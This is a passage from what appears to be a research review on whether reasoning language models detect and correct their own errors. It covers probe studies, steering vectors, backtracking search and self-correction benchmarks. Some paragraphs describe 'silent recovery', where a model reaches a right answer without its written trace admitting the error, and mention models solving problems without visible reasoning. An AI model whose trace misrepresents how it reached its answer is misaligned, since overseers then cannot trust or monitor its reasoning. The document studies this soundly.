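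Difficulty alone can produce a very high AUROC. Suppose a model gets nine of ten attempts right on an easy problem and one of ten right on a hard one. A probe that only recognises the problem, and gives every attempt at the hard one the higher error score, would have an AUROC of 0.90 without any information about how each attempt is going. Of the 100 possible pairs of a wrong attempt and a right one, 81 pair a wrong attempt at the hard problem with a right attempt at the easy one, so the probe orders them correctly. It orders one pair incorrectly, and the other 18 come from the same problem, so they tie and count as half.

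Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general rule as

AUROC (all pairs) = λ × AUROC (same problem) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (different problems)

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. If researchers collect only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and the score can't show whether the probe tracks the attempt or the problem.

Bulut then showed how much this matters in real data. In a public collection of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 attempts, he predicted whether each attempt was right from the model's success on its other attempts at the same problem, without looking at the trace. This scored 0.873, well inside the range that researchers report for probes. He also rebuilt a published experiment in which a probe predicts success from the first four tokens. The probe scored 0.849 across problems, close to the published figure. When he compared attempts at the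 same problem, using 22 problems with 256 attempts each, it scored 0.496, no better than chance.

Yuan and colleagues also compared a model's right and wrong attempts at the same problems, and the probe's signal was weaker but still present. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's error score averaged 0.28 on right attempts and 0.48 on wrong ones, a gap of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below the headline 0.95. In three other models the gap ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. In the distilled reasoning model, right attempts had slightly higher error scores than wrong ones, but with only 14 usable problems this could easily be chance.

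Probes do seem to detect something specific to the individual attempt. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a looped model similar to Huginn. Among answers where the model had not yet stated a result, a probe on the first 48 tokens predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.76. A good classifier of the visible text could do about as well across questions, but a signal remained between two answers to the same question. Bulut also found a small signal between attempts at the same problem after training a probe specifically to find one. Most of it came from three problems, and in two of those the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. A probe that detects this has found a real difference between attempts, but not a mistake in a step.

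Detection in the strict sense would mean that hidden states change when an error appears. To look for this, Subhnil and colleagues first found the step that ruined each trace. They cut a trace at successive points, had the model continue from each point 8 or 16 times, and looked for the step after which almost no continuation reached the right answer. This step tends to come late, so a natural baseline is a rule that guesses its position from the length of the trace alone. On the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this baseline in any of ten runs. An average of five probes beat it in one of two set-ups.

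Their probe for final correctness had a related weakness. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it gave a passing score to 81 per cent of the traces that a single step had ruined, although its confidence did drop somewhat at the ruinous step, even compared with steps at similar positions. Because the researchers report that their labels were noisy and that they sometimes read the hidden state at the wrong token, a better probe may still detect the step.

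Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found the opposite pattern, in which a probe could detect errors but not predict their effect. They placed a wrong intermediate value in an arithmetic problem, such as one that was off by one or ten times too large. The probe separated these contexts from clean ones with a score above 0.98 in all five set-ups, including a small reasoning model, but it was close to chance at predicting whether the planted error would spoil the final answer. However, most of the detection signal was already present after the model's first layer, which is unlikely to have checked any arithmetic. The probe may have relied partly on surface features of the wrong numbers, as the researchers partly concede, although it also detected types of error that were not in its training data.

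The best evidence that reasoning models evaluate what they have written comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They split the traces of six open reasoning models wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively" began a new line of reasoning. Another model graded the answer each stretch reached, and a probe then predicted whether that answer was right. Every probe scored above 0.7 on problems like those it had trained on, and some scored above 0.9. Most were also well calibrated, so about 80 per cent of answers rated 0.8 were right. The probes worked less well when moved between mathematics and logic puzzles, so they don't measure one general sense of correctness.

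These probes apply after the model has written an answer that can be right or wrong, so a low score could reflect real detection. Difficulty may still explain part of the result. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their probes with one given only the question, and Bulut predicts that the scores would shrink under that comparison.

### Is the signal of any use to the model?

A property can be easy for an experimenter to read without affecting what the model does. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their signal to make models more accurate, and none worked reliably.

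First they removed the part of each hidden state that lay along the direction defined by the probe's weights, while the model was writing. At best, accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 6 points. Then they used the probe to choose among attempts. With 12 attempts per problem, the smaller model had at least one right attempt on 88 per cent of problems. Picking the attempt with the lowest error score gave 62 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 per cent for picking at random and 75 per cent for a majority vote. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe did slightly worse than picking at random.

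Asking for a second try didn't help either. Accuracy fell by 3 points when the model always retried, and rose by only 1 point when the researchers triggered a retry on only the wrong answers. Even perfect error detection would therefore have gained almost nothing, so this result concerns the model's ability to repair its work. The researchers also mixed hidden states from a correct attempt into a new one. An equal mixture made the smaller model's output incoherent and cut its accuracy from 65 per cent to zero.

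Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal" and compare it to a thermometer, which can show a fever but not cure it. Their experiments did fail, but the failures don't quite establish that conclusion. Using the probe to choose among attempts failed as one would expect if the probe mostly reflects how hard the problem is. The mixing experiment damaged the model so badly that it tests very little. The first experiment removed the error signal, which should make revision less likely if the signal leads the model to revise. To find out whether the model uses the signal, one would strengthen it and count the revisions.

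Early results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models leave useful information unused. When the researchers stopped a model as soon as their probe's confidence in an intermediate answer passed 0.85, it wrote 24 per cent fewer tokens, and accuracy fell only from 88.6 to 88.2 per cent. A model that fully used the same information would presumably have stopped earlier by itself. But this finding concerns needless re-checks of right answers, and doesn't show that the model fails to use signs that an answer is wrong.

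Other experiments have decoded the right answer from a model that gives a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), models had to report a value from earlier in their input. When the model named the wrong value, a probe on its final layer identified the right one 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. But a probe's accuracy on errors alone can be misleading. If a model chooses between two options, the right answer on every error is the option it didn't choose, so a probe that detects the model's choice and reverses it will score 100 per cent on errors, even if the model had no information about the right answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) argue formally in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* that success on errors alone can't show that a model had information and discarded it.

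### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for behavioural signs that models detect errors they don't mention. They used GPT-5 to write the first lines of a reasoning trace, ending in an arithmetic error, then placed these lines at the start of a reasoning model's trace and let the model continue. In one example, a woman collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The planted lines contain the error 3 + 4 = 6, and the model goes on to reason that 10 eggs are left and that she earns 20 dollars. But in its final answer to the user, it writes 3 + 4 = 7, 9 eggs and the correct total of 18 dollars, without mentioning the discrepancy.

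Some reasoning models often recover silently from planted errors, giving the right final answer without correcting the error in the written trace. On a set of school-level problems, three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 did this in 55 to 78 per cent of cases and openly corrected the error in under 6 per cent. On a harder set, they recovered silently in 41 to 59 per cent of cases. Qwen3-4B, a different reasoning model, openly corrected 43 per cent of the planted errors on the easier set and 82 per cent on the harder one, and recovered silently much less often. Earlier researchers had seen silent recovery too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) treats it as one of the ways a written trace can fail to reflect how a model reached its answer.

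Phan and colleagues attribute silent recovery to a "hidden critique ability", an internal mechanism that detects the error and triggers a correction. However, the same models rarely recovered from their own mistakes in this way. Without planted errors, a wrong trace was followed by a right answer in at most 1.9 per cent of all cases, partly because the models made few reasoning errors. They recovered in 0 to 11 per cent of the wrong traces, depending on the model and the problem set, which is still far below the rate for planted errors.

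A simpler explanation is that the model solves the problem a second time when it writes up the answer. A model with the numbers 3 and 4 in its context will almost certainly write 7 after "3 + 4 =", whether or not anything in it has responded to the earlier 6. This would also explain why natural mistakes persist. These models would hardly ever make GPT-5's slips themselves, so a second attempt corrects them. A model's own mistakes more often come from misunderstanding the problem or lacking a method, so it is likely to repeat them.

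Phan and colleagues ran two tests to address this objection. The first hid the question, so that the model had only the faulty trace to work from. The second made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Silent recovery on the school-level problems became less frequent but persisted, at 41 to 67 per cent in the first test and 32 to 63 per cent in the second for the three distilled models. These results don't rule out a fresh solution, although the researchers conclude that they do. The faulty trace usually repeats the facts needed to solve the problem. In the egg example, the trace contains the 3, the 4, the 16 and the price, so hiding the question removes almost none of the information needed.

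In a further test, the researchers ended the reasoning immediately after the planted error. Recovery on the school-level problems held steady or rose, and for Qwen3-4B it increased from 20 to 81 per cent. This suggests that the model, with no wrong conclusion written yet, worked out the answer from the start. The researchers ruled out memorised answers as an explanation by showing that recovery persisted on newly written problems. A model can also work out an answer again without a written trace. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

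### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues also tried to isolate the mechanism inside the models. For 1,000 questions, they recorded the average hidden state while the model wrote its final answer under two conditions: after a faulty trace from which it recovered, and after a sound trace. They then averaged the differences:

v = average over questions of (h after a faulty trace − h after a sound trace)

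They call v the critique vector. To interpret it, they converted it into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words included "Wait", "however" and "But actually" for one model and "Nope", "wrongly" and "Actually" for another.

They then steered the models by adding a multiple of v to the hidden states at one layer as the model writes: h′ = h + αv. The models became better at finding errors in other people's solutions with α = 1 and worse with α = −1. On one benchmark, positive steering raised the share of faulty solutions in which they correctly identified the faulty step by about 5 percentage points. On the school-level problems with planted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77 to nearly 90 per cent with positive steering and fell to just over 50 per cent with negative steering. As a check, they also added the model's representation of the word "wrong",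 which had no consistent effect.

The results were much weaker on ordinary problems with no planted errors. Across four models and four benchmarks, accuracy was higher with steering in seven of the 16 comparisons, unchanged in seven and lower in two. The gains on AIME were one or two problems out of 30.

What the vector represents is also uncertain. Hidden states after a faulty trace differ from those after a sound one in many ways. One difference is that the model is writing an answer that contradicts the trace, which would explain words like "however" as well as error detection would. Phan and colleagues tried to exclude the effect of the faulty text by training a second probe to separate recovered from unrecovered cases, all with planted errors. It scored 0.89 or more on the school-level problems, but they averaged the hidden states over the words of the final answer. By then a recovered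 answer already contradicts the trace and an unrecovered one agrees with it, so a probe could separate the two without detecting whatever caused the recovery.

### Why steering helped in one study and not the other

The two studies appear to disagree about whether an internal error signal can improve a model's reasoning, but they tested different interventions on different kinds of model. Yuan and colleagues subtracted a direction that separates traces ending in wrong answers from traces ending in right ones. That direction probably reflects difficulty to a large extent, and making the hidden state look as if the problem were easier gives the model no new way to solve it. Phan and colleagues added a direction linked to words of disagreement, which makes the model more likely to object to the text so far. They also used reasoning models, which already tend to revise, while Yuan and colleagues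 steered two models that don't.

The problems also differed in difficulty. A model can easily fix a planted "3 + 4 = 6" once it doubts it, but it often lacks the ability to correct its natural failures. On ordinary problems, Phan and colleagues found small, uneven gains, much like the gain of at most 4 points that Yuan and colleagues report.

Adding doubt may also help without improving detection. Theron replaced the model's own confidence figure at the first wrong step of a trace with 10 per cent. Models then reached the right answer more often than when he inserted 95 per cent, by 4 to 23 percentage points. Inserting the same doubt after correct steps lowered their success by up to 23 points. In terms of hits and false alarms, the model became more willing to revise any step, and the gain came from Theron's knowledge of where the error was. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic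 Information Allocation under Uncertainty* found that a bare "Hmm, I'm not sure" led some failed traces to the right answer without pointing to any mistake, but it tested only traces that were already wrong.

Phan and colleagues' vector may slightly improve error detection, beyond making models more suspicious. It raised overall accuracy by 1 to 7 points for all four models on both error-finding benchmarks, which include sound solutions. However, a model that is too reluctant to report errors will also score higher if it becomes more suspicious of every solution, and the researchers mention that positive steering led Qwen3-4B to reject some sound solutions. Without hit and false-alarm rates at matching levels of suspicion, it's hard to tell whether the vector improved detection or only made the models more suspicious.

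### Awareness of whose errors?

"Awareness" is a strong word for these signals. In research on people, it usually implies that the person can report the error, and the models in these experiments gave no report or a misleading one. A signal without a report isn't strange in itself, since people's brains also respond to some errors that they never notice. But "hidden error awareness" covers at least two claims. The claim that a model's hidden states forecast failure is well supported, while the evidence from natural errors that they respond to particular mistakes is thin.

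The clearest responses to particular mistakes come from experiments in which the model did not write the mistakes itself. Goel and colleagues generated the mistakes with a program, and Phan and colleagues used GPT-5. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on steps from existing solutions, paired with faulty versions that GPT-4o wrote. Some of these probes distinguished sound steps from faulty ones with up to 85 per cent accuracy. A separate classifier built on the same signals could also choose better next steps from several candidates.

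In all three experiments the model was processing an error it hadn't made. Its hidden states could register only that a sum was false, which is the kind of judgement the content reading describes. The experiments don't show whether a model responds differently to the same false sum when it generated the sum itself. Testing that would require comparing the two cases directly.

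## Is recovering from a failed attempt already self-monitoring?

For decades, programmers have used backtracking search, in which a program detects a failed attempt, returns to an earlier point and tries something else. Few people would say that such a program monitors its own thinking, although from the outside it does much of what a reasoning model does when it drops one approach for another.

### Four queens

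In the four-queens puzzle, the player places four queens on a four-by-four board so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Each row must hold exactly one queen, so a program can work down the board and try the columns in each row from left to right.

1. The first queen goes in column 1. It attacks columns 1 and 2 of the second row, so the second queen goes in column 3. Together the two queens attack every square in the third row, which is a dead end.
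2. The program takes back the second queen and puts it in column 4. The third row now has one free square, in column 2. With queens in columns 1, 4 and 2, the fourth row has no free square, which is another dead end.
3. The third and second rows offer no other choices, so the program takes back all three queens and moves the first to column 2. The next queens then fit in columns 4, 1 and 3, which solves the puzzle.

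The program placed a queen eight times and took one back four times. It needed only a list of the columns in use and a test for whether one queen attacks another. If a programmer made it print "Wait, that doesn't work" at each dead end, its output would look much like a reasoning trace.

### Programs that record their own inferences

The four-queens program always undoes its latest choice first, even when an earlier one caused the failure. The *Handbook of Satisfiability* calls this chronological backtracking. Better programs keep a record of how they reached each conclusion, which makes them stronger candidates for self-monitoring.

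Stallman and Sussman (1976) described an early example, a circuit-analysis program, in *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis*. The program attaches a justification to every fact it deduces, naming the rule and the earlier facts it used. When an analysis fails, it uses these justifications to narrow the search by going back to the assumptions on which the failure depends, a method called dependency-directed backtracking. Sussman (1977) argued in *Electrical Design* that creating and removing bugs is an unavoidable part of solving a complex problem, so every result needs a record of the assumptions behind it.

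Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, turned such records into a general-purpose component. A truth maintenance system stores the justifications for a program's beliefs and works out which beliefs they support. If such a system held the conclusions of the pencil trace in Section 1, "there are 72 pencils" would have a justification naming "there are 6 boxes" and "each box holds 12". If the program then withdrew "there are 6 boxes", the system would also withdraw "there are 72 pencils". Doyle presented this as progress towards a computer system that can "understand and reason about its own reasoning faculties".

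The modern SAT solver is the strongest case. A SAT problem lists conditions on true-or-false variables, and the solver must find values that meet every condition or prove that none exist. Marques-Silva and Sakallah's *GRASP* (1999) describes a solver that chooses a value for a variable, works out which other values that choice forces, and links each forced value to the values that forced it. When the result breaks a condition, the solver traces the links back to the choices responsible.

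In an invented example, a dinner party host sets four conditions. If Ann and Cal both come, Dee comes. Cal and Dee can't both come. If Ann comes without Cal, Eve comes. Ann and Eve can't both come.

The solver invites Ann, then Ben, then Cal. The first condition then requires Dee, which breaks the second. Dee is there because of Ann and Cal, so the solver records a new condition, that Ann and Cal can't both come. Since Ann is still invited, this rules out Cal. Without Cal, Eve must come, which breaks the fourth condition. The solver traces this failure back, through the new condition, to Ann alone, so it skips the choice about Ben and withdraws Ann's invitation. A program that backtracks chronologically would have tried leaving Ben out first and run into both failures again.

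The handbook lists learning from conflicts in this way among the key techniques of state-of-the-art solvers.

### The argument and two replies

These programs challenge the inference from "it recovered from a failed attempt" to "it was monitoring itself". The argument has two premises:

1. A backtracking program detects that an attempt has failed, undoes part of it and goes on to succeed.
2. A backtracking program does not monitor its own thinking.
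3. Therefore, recovering from a failed attempt is not enough for monitoring one's own thinking.

The argument is valid, and its first premise is plainly true. It removes one reason to think that reasoning models monitor themselves, but it doesn't show that they don't, since people can monitor their own thinking while they backtrack through the four-queens puzzle. The argument applies whether a model writes out its backtracking or backtracks only in its hidden states, as the model that Cui and Ye studied does.

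One could reject the second premise on the grounds that search programs do monitor themselves, in a thin sense. Turing (1950) gave this idea some support. He wrote that when a machine is solving an equation, the equation is in a sense its subject matter, and that a machine that observes the results of its own behaviour and modifies its programs can be its own subject matter in the same sense. Conflict analysis in GRASP roughly fits this description, because it takes the solver's own inferences as input and changes what the solver does next.

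The four-queens program is much harder to describe as self-monitoring. Its list of columns records only the current position, so after the first queen moves to column 2, nothing in the list shows that the program tried column 1. One counterexample is enough, so the argument can rest on this program without GRASP. Someone could still stretch "self-monitoring" to cover the four-queens program, but then the claim that a reasoning model monitors itself would mean very little.

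McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, set a much stricter standard. He wanted a program to observe how it arrived at its beliefs and to form sentences about them that it could reason with, so that it could answer questions such as "Why don't I believe P?" Truth maintenance goes part of the way, because other processes can consult the recorded justifications. GRASP uses its links only to find new conditions and a place to jump back to. Doyle later described truth maintenance systems more cautiously than he had at first, writing that they work from "records of inferences or computations" and that calling the stored items beliefs is often a convenience.

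A second reply in defense of the second premise is that search programs evaluate positions and never themselves. That is clearly right about four queens, where the program only tests squares. GRASP is less straightforward because it examines its own chain of inferences. But the condition it derives from them, that Ann and Cal can't both come, is a fact about the dinner. It follows from the host's four conditions and would be true even if nobody had ever searched for a guest list. That is why the solver can safely keep the conditions it records. If a programmer gave the conflict analysis another solver's record, it would derive the same condition.

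GRASP therefore starts from its own inferences and produces a conclusion about the problem. It never produces one about itself, such as that it tends to invite Ann too early. Other AI systems reason about how to use their own computation, which researchers call metareasoning, but conflict analysis doesn't require it. On the content reading, a reasoning model works in much the same way, taking its own text as input and producing a judgement about a sum.

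### Dead ends and mistakes

A third reply is that the argument is sound but doesn't apply to reasoning models, because they also correct mistakes, which search programs don't do. A dead end is a position from which no solution is possible, even though every step leading to it was carried out properly. For example, queens in columns 1, 4 and 2 break no rule but leave no safe square for a fourth. A mistake is a step that was carried out wrongly, such as "3 + 4 = 6". Getting out of a dead end requires choosing a different step, whereas a mistake is corrected by redoing the same step properly.

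Computer scientists often use the same word for mistakes and for reasonable choices that don't work out. Marques-Silva and Sakallah write that their solver can "learn from the mistake that led to the conflict", but inviting Ann was a reasonable choice.

A backtracking program relies on its own operations being correct. According to the handbook, once a chronological search has tried both values of its first variable and undone that choice, it can report that the problem has no solution. This is sound only if every operation worked. Marques-Silva and Sakallah prove that the GRASP algorithm is correct and complete, but their proof doesn't cover every physical run. Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", which come from mechanical or electrical faults, from "errors of conclusion", such as typing a false equation. He noted that abstract machines, by definition, can't make errors of functioning.

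Suppose a brief fault makes the four-queens program wrongly find column 3 of the last row under attack when the other queens are in columns 2, 4 and 1. The program will abandon a correct solution as if it were a dead end. A truth maintenance system has a similar weakness. If an addition rule returned 6 for 3 + 4 and a contradiction followed, the system could withdraw an assumption, or perhaps the rule itself. Its justifications record which rule produced the 6, but they don't allow for the possibility that the rule was sound and the calculation went wrong.

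Someone who checks a piece of reasoning allows for the possibility that it contains a mistake. A search program could give up on doubling, as the model does in the pencil trace, but ordinary backtracking has no step like changing the 6 to 7. A study that counts every change of plan, like that of d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, therefore groups abandoned approaches with corrected mistakes. The corrected mistakes are the better place to look for self-monitoring.

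They are still not enough for self-monitoring, because a teacher marking a pupil's homework also allows that a step was badly done. The third reply shows that reasoning models do more than search, but it isn't evidence against the view that they re-evaluate content rather than monitor themselves.

### Language models that learned to search

Some researchers have trained language models on the records of search programs. Because these models do their own arithmetic, they can make mistakes as well as run into dead ends.

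*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used the number game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In an example from *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), the numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and the target is 10. The search first tries 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10, and gets 13 and 7 from them. It goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 5 and 6, and gets 11 and 1. Then it tries 2 + 3 = 5, and 5 + 5 = 10 solves the puzzle. The written trace includes every failed branch.

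Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 such traces with 12 search strategies and trained a 250-million-parameter model on them from scratch. Only about 57 per cent of the traces reached a solution. They trained a second model on only the correct solutions to the same 500,000 problems. On new puzzles, the model trained on searches solved 51 per cent and the second model solved 26 per cent, so learning from failed branches helped. After further training that rewarded success, the search model solved about 36 per cent of a set of problems that the original search programs had failed to solve.

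These models learned more than a fixed procedure. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) found that after reinforcement learning, a model trained on a program's search traces no longer made the same number of wrong moves as that program on each problem.

Gandhi and colleagues say their method shows models "productive mistakes". These are dead ends in this report's terms, since a program did the arithmetic in the training traces and presumably got it right. The trained model, however, made about two arithmetic errors per trace. If it wrote 2 + 3 = 6 in the small example, it would be left with 5 and 6, find that 11 and 1 both miss the target, and abandon a branch that contains a solution. The text would look like an ordinary dead end. Training had shown the model how to leave dead ends, but probably never how to go back and correct a sum.

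A model can also copy the form of a search without its logic. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on search traces for cryptarithms, puzzles in which symbols stand for unknown digits. A search program solved 71 per cent of one set of these puzzles, but the model never solved more than 7 per cent with any of eleven trace designs. It got the arithmetic right on 97 to 100 per cent of lines, but judged correctly whether to keep or drop a candidate only 16 to 57 per cent of the time. In one line it worked out that 6 × 4 ends in 4, the digit it needed, and then concluded that nothing matched.

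The four-queens program always derives the verdict "dead end" from its test, but in Patel's model the verdict had become a phrase that tends to come at the end of a line. When Patel supplied the meaning of the symbols, which removed most of the need to search, the model solved 57 per cent of the puzzles instead of 3 per cent. So it could do the task but could not carry out the search it was imitating. This evidence comes from one kind of puzzle, and reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning may tie their verdicts to their tests more closely. But it shows that a trace can contain a detailed check whose result the model does not use.

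Training on searches can also create internal signals about progress. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a 3-million-parameter model on harder Countdown puzzles, with an explicit marker for each return to an earlier state. They then trained probes that could read from the model's internal states whether the target was still reachable from the current numbers and whether the final answer would be right. The probes for the final answer reached an AUROC of about 0.94 near the end of the trace, though differences in difficulty between puzzles probably account for part of that score.

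The target is reachable if the position is not a dead end. This depends only on the numbers left and the target, not on who made the earlier moves. An internal signal that a search is "on track" can therefore be an evaluation of the position, even if it sounds like self-judgement. Nwadike and colleagues also added the directions they had found to the model's internal states, but none consistently improved its reasoning.

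In other systems, a different program detects the failure. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, the model emits a marker to backtrack, and the software running it deletes the failed branch and inserts a short note, for example that a step broke the rule of filling exactly one empty cell. In another setting, the software deletes the branch without leaving a note. The model can then recover with nothing in its input to show that it failed, like the four-queens program after its first queen moves.

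### Hardware that checks itself

The difference between dead ends and mistakes doesn't fully explain the difference between search and self-monitoring, because some hardware checks whether its own operations went wrong. Error-correcting memory is the most common example. Suppose a memory stores four bits in a square, with 1 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 1 in the bottom row. It also stores a check bit for each row and column, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The row check bits are therefore 1 and 0, and the column check bits are 0 and 1.

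If a fault flips the bottom-left bit to 0, the second row and the first column no longer agree with their check bits. The faulty bit must be where they cross, so the memory flips it back. Real memories use codes that need fewer check bits but work on the same principle. Many computers also log these corrections, and some stop using a part of memory that keeps failing. A computer like this allows for its own errors, reports them and changes its behaviour because of them, but nobody would credit it with metacognition.

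A memory chip that corrects its own errors doesn't think, so it has no thinking to monitor. This shows that a check on one's own operation isn't enough for self-monitoring either, because the check must also bear on the reasoning. Reasoning models usually run on computers with error-correcting memory. When a model writes "3 + 4 = 6", that memory can pass every check, since it stored the symbols exactly as the model produced them. In Turing's terms, the model has made an error of conclusion without any error of functioning in the hardware.

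Engineers can also apply the check to the results of a calculation. Some safety-critical computers run the same calculation on two processors and raise an alarm if the results differ. The double-check in the pencil trace is similar, because the model calculates the answer in two ways and gets 84 both times. Neither the computer nor the model needs to examine its own thinking to compare the results.

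The challenge therefore shows that leaving a dead end, correcting a false step, or confirming a result by a second route is not, on its own, evidence of self-monitoring. Self-monitoring could still be as simple as a check bit, if the process responded to the gap between the favoured token and the sampled one (Section 1), because it would then be checking how the model produced the step. Such a process would also fail in a recognisable way, catching a 6 sampled when the model strongly favoured 7 but missing a 6 that the model itself favoured.

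## Must the model start the re-check by itself?

Error-correcting memory checks its contents whether or not anything has gone wrong, because engineers built it to. A student who stops to check a result because it looks odd seems to be doing something different, since her own reaction to the work prompts her to. This suggests a further requirement, the self-initiation condition, under which checking counts as self-monitoring only if the system's own state triggers it.

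The double-check of 84 in the pencil trace could have had several causes. The user may have asked the model to check its answer. The model may check every answer before it finishes, because training rewarded attempts that did so. Or its hidden states may have reflected something about this attempt, such as a weak preference for one of the digits it wrote. Only this last cause would meet the condition. A habit of checking belongs to the model, but it works the same way whether the calculation was right or wrong.

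The prompt shows whether anyone asked for the check, but if no one did, a reader can't tell from the trace whether the check came from habit or doubt. Long and colleagues found that reflective steps took up the largest share of the trace on the easiest problems, which suggests that much spontaneous re-checking is habit.

### Asking for a correction

Researchers first studied self-correction by prompting for it, usually by asking a model to answer a question, then criticise its answer, then improve it. Before reasoning models appeared, Huang and colleagues found that, without helpful information in the prompts, models struggled to correct their own reasoning this way and often did worse after trying. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe this finding as perhaps the most direct challenge to optimism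 about self-correction. The finding concerns older models, but the problem it identified persists. A request to find the flaw implies that there is one, so a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones will spoil some of the good ones.

In the s1 project (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues used a much smaller prompt, the word "Wait". They appended it to the reasoning of a model they had fine-tuned, which forced the model to reason for longer, and accuracy improved. "Wait" doesn't indicate whether there is a mistake or where it might be, so the improvement might come from the extra reasoning and not from detecting errors.

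### What a forced second pass achieved

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, who had found that spontaneous shifts went with worse answers in mathematics, also tested what happens when researchers force a model to reconsider. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model attempted each mathematics problem once. They then queried it again under the same settings, adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Over 320,000 pairs of attempts, accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent.

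In 50,574 pairs a wrong answer became right, and in 23,500 a right answer became wrong. These counts make the model look about twice as good at repairing answers as at spoiling them. But it had about 217,000 wrong answers to repair and only 103,000 right ones to spoil. As a share of what was available, it repaired 23 per cent and spoiled 23 per cent. The same calculation for the other tests gives a mixed picture:

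| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 7% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

A model that cannot detect errors could produce the figures in the first row, and so could one that detects them fairly well. Suppose the first model discarded 46 per cent of its initial answers at random, and 51 per cent of the replacements were right. It would turn 23 per cent of its wrong answers into right ones (0.46 × 0.51) and 23 per cent of its right answers into wrong ones (0.46 × 0.49), and its accuracy would rise by about 8 points. The second model would produce the same totals if it discarded 78 per cent of its wrong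 answers and corrected 30 per cent of those, while discarding 23 per cent of its right answers and replacing them all with wrong ones. Its d′ would be about 1.5, compared with 0 for the first model.

The crossword row shows that a gain in accuracy is weak evidence of error detection. The model spoiled 62 per cent of its right answers (5,004), yet accuracy rose slightly because it also corrected a small share of its many wrong answers (5,380). Such similar numbers are what one would expect if the model had simply tried each clue again.

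d'Aliberti and Ribeiro don't report the obvious control, a second pass without the cue, so we can't separate the effect of telling the model to reconsider from the effect of giving it another attempt. The cue also asks the model to think step by step, a request researchers have long used to elicit more careful reasoning on a first attempt, when there is no earlier error to find. In a follow-up they tried three other cues, but each of these also told the model that something was, or might be, wrong. They don't make clear whether the model could see its first attempt during the second pass. If it couldn't, the second pass did not check the first.

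### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models that leave an error alone are unable to correct it or just don't start. It placed the same injected error either in the user's message, along with the question, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. When a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, one model corrected the sum. When the same sentence was in its own reply, the model ended the reply without comment.

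Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. A model that recovers from 80 per cent of the user's errors and 28 per cent of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65 per cent. Across 14 open models that were not reasoning models, the average was 64.5 per cent. The errors ranged from trivially wrong answers to faulty steps in competition mathematics.

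Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average, without extra training. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 12 per cent of cases, which rose to 87 per cent when "Wait" was added. Its ordinary reasoning mode reached 84 per cent. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct most of these errors but didn't use it until an external cue made them continue.

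This result is striking but easy to overstate. Every item contained an error, so the figures can't show how many correct answers "Wait" would have led the models to abandon. The models also hadn't made the errors themselves. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, since a model that misunderstands a problem will probably misunderstand it in a user's message too.

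Tsui claims only that the position of the text in the conversation matters, although the term "blind spot" also suggests that a model misses its own errors because they are its own. A model is expected to reply to an assertion in a user's message, but it can naturally stop after ending its own reply with "The answer is 3". The design can't separate these effects from the effect of authorship, because moving the error between the user's turn and the model's also changes whether the model has just begun a reply or could reasonably end one.

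### Why do models miss errors in their own replies?

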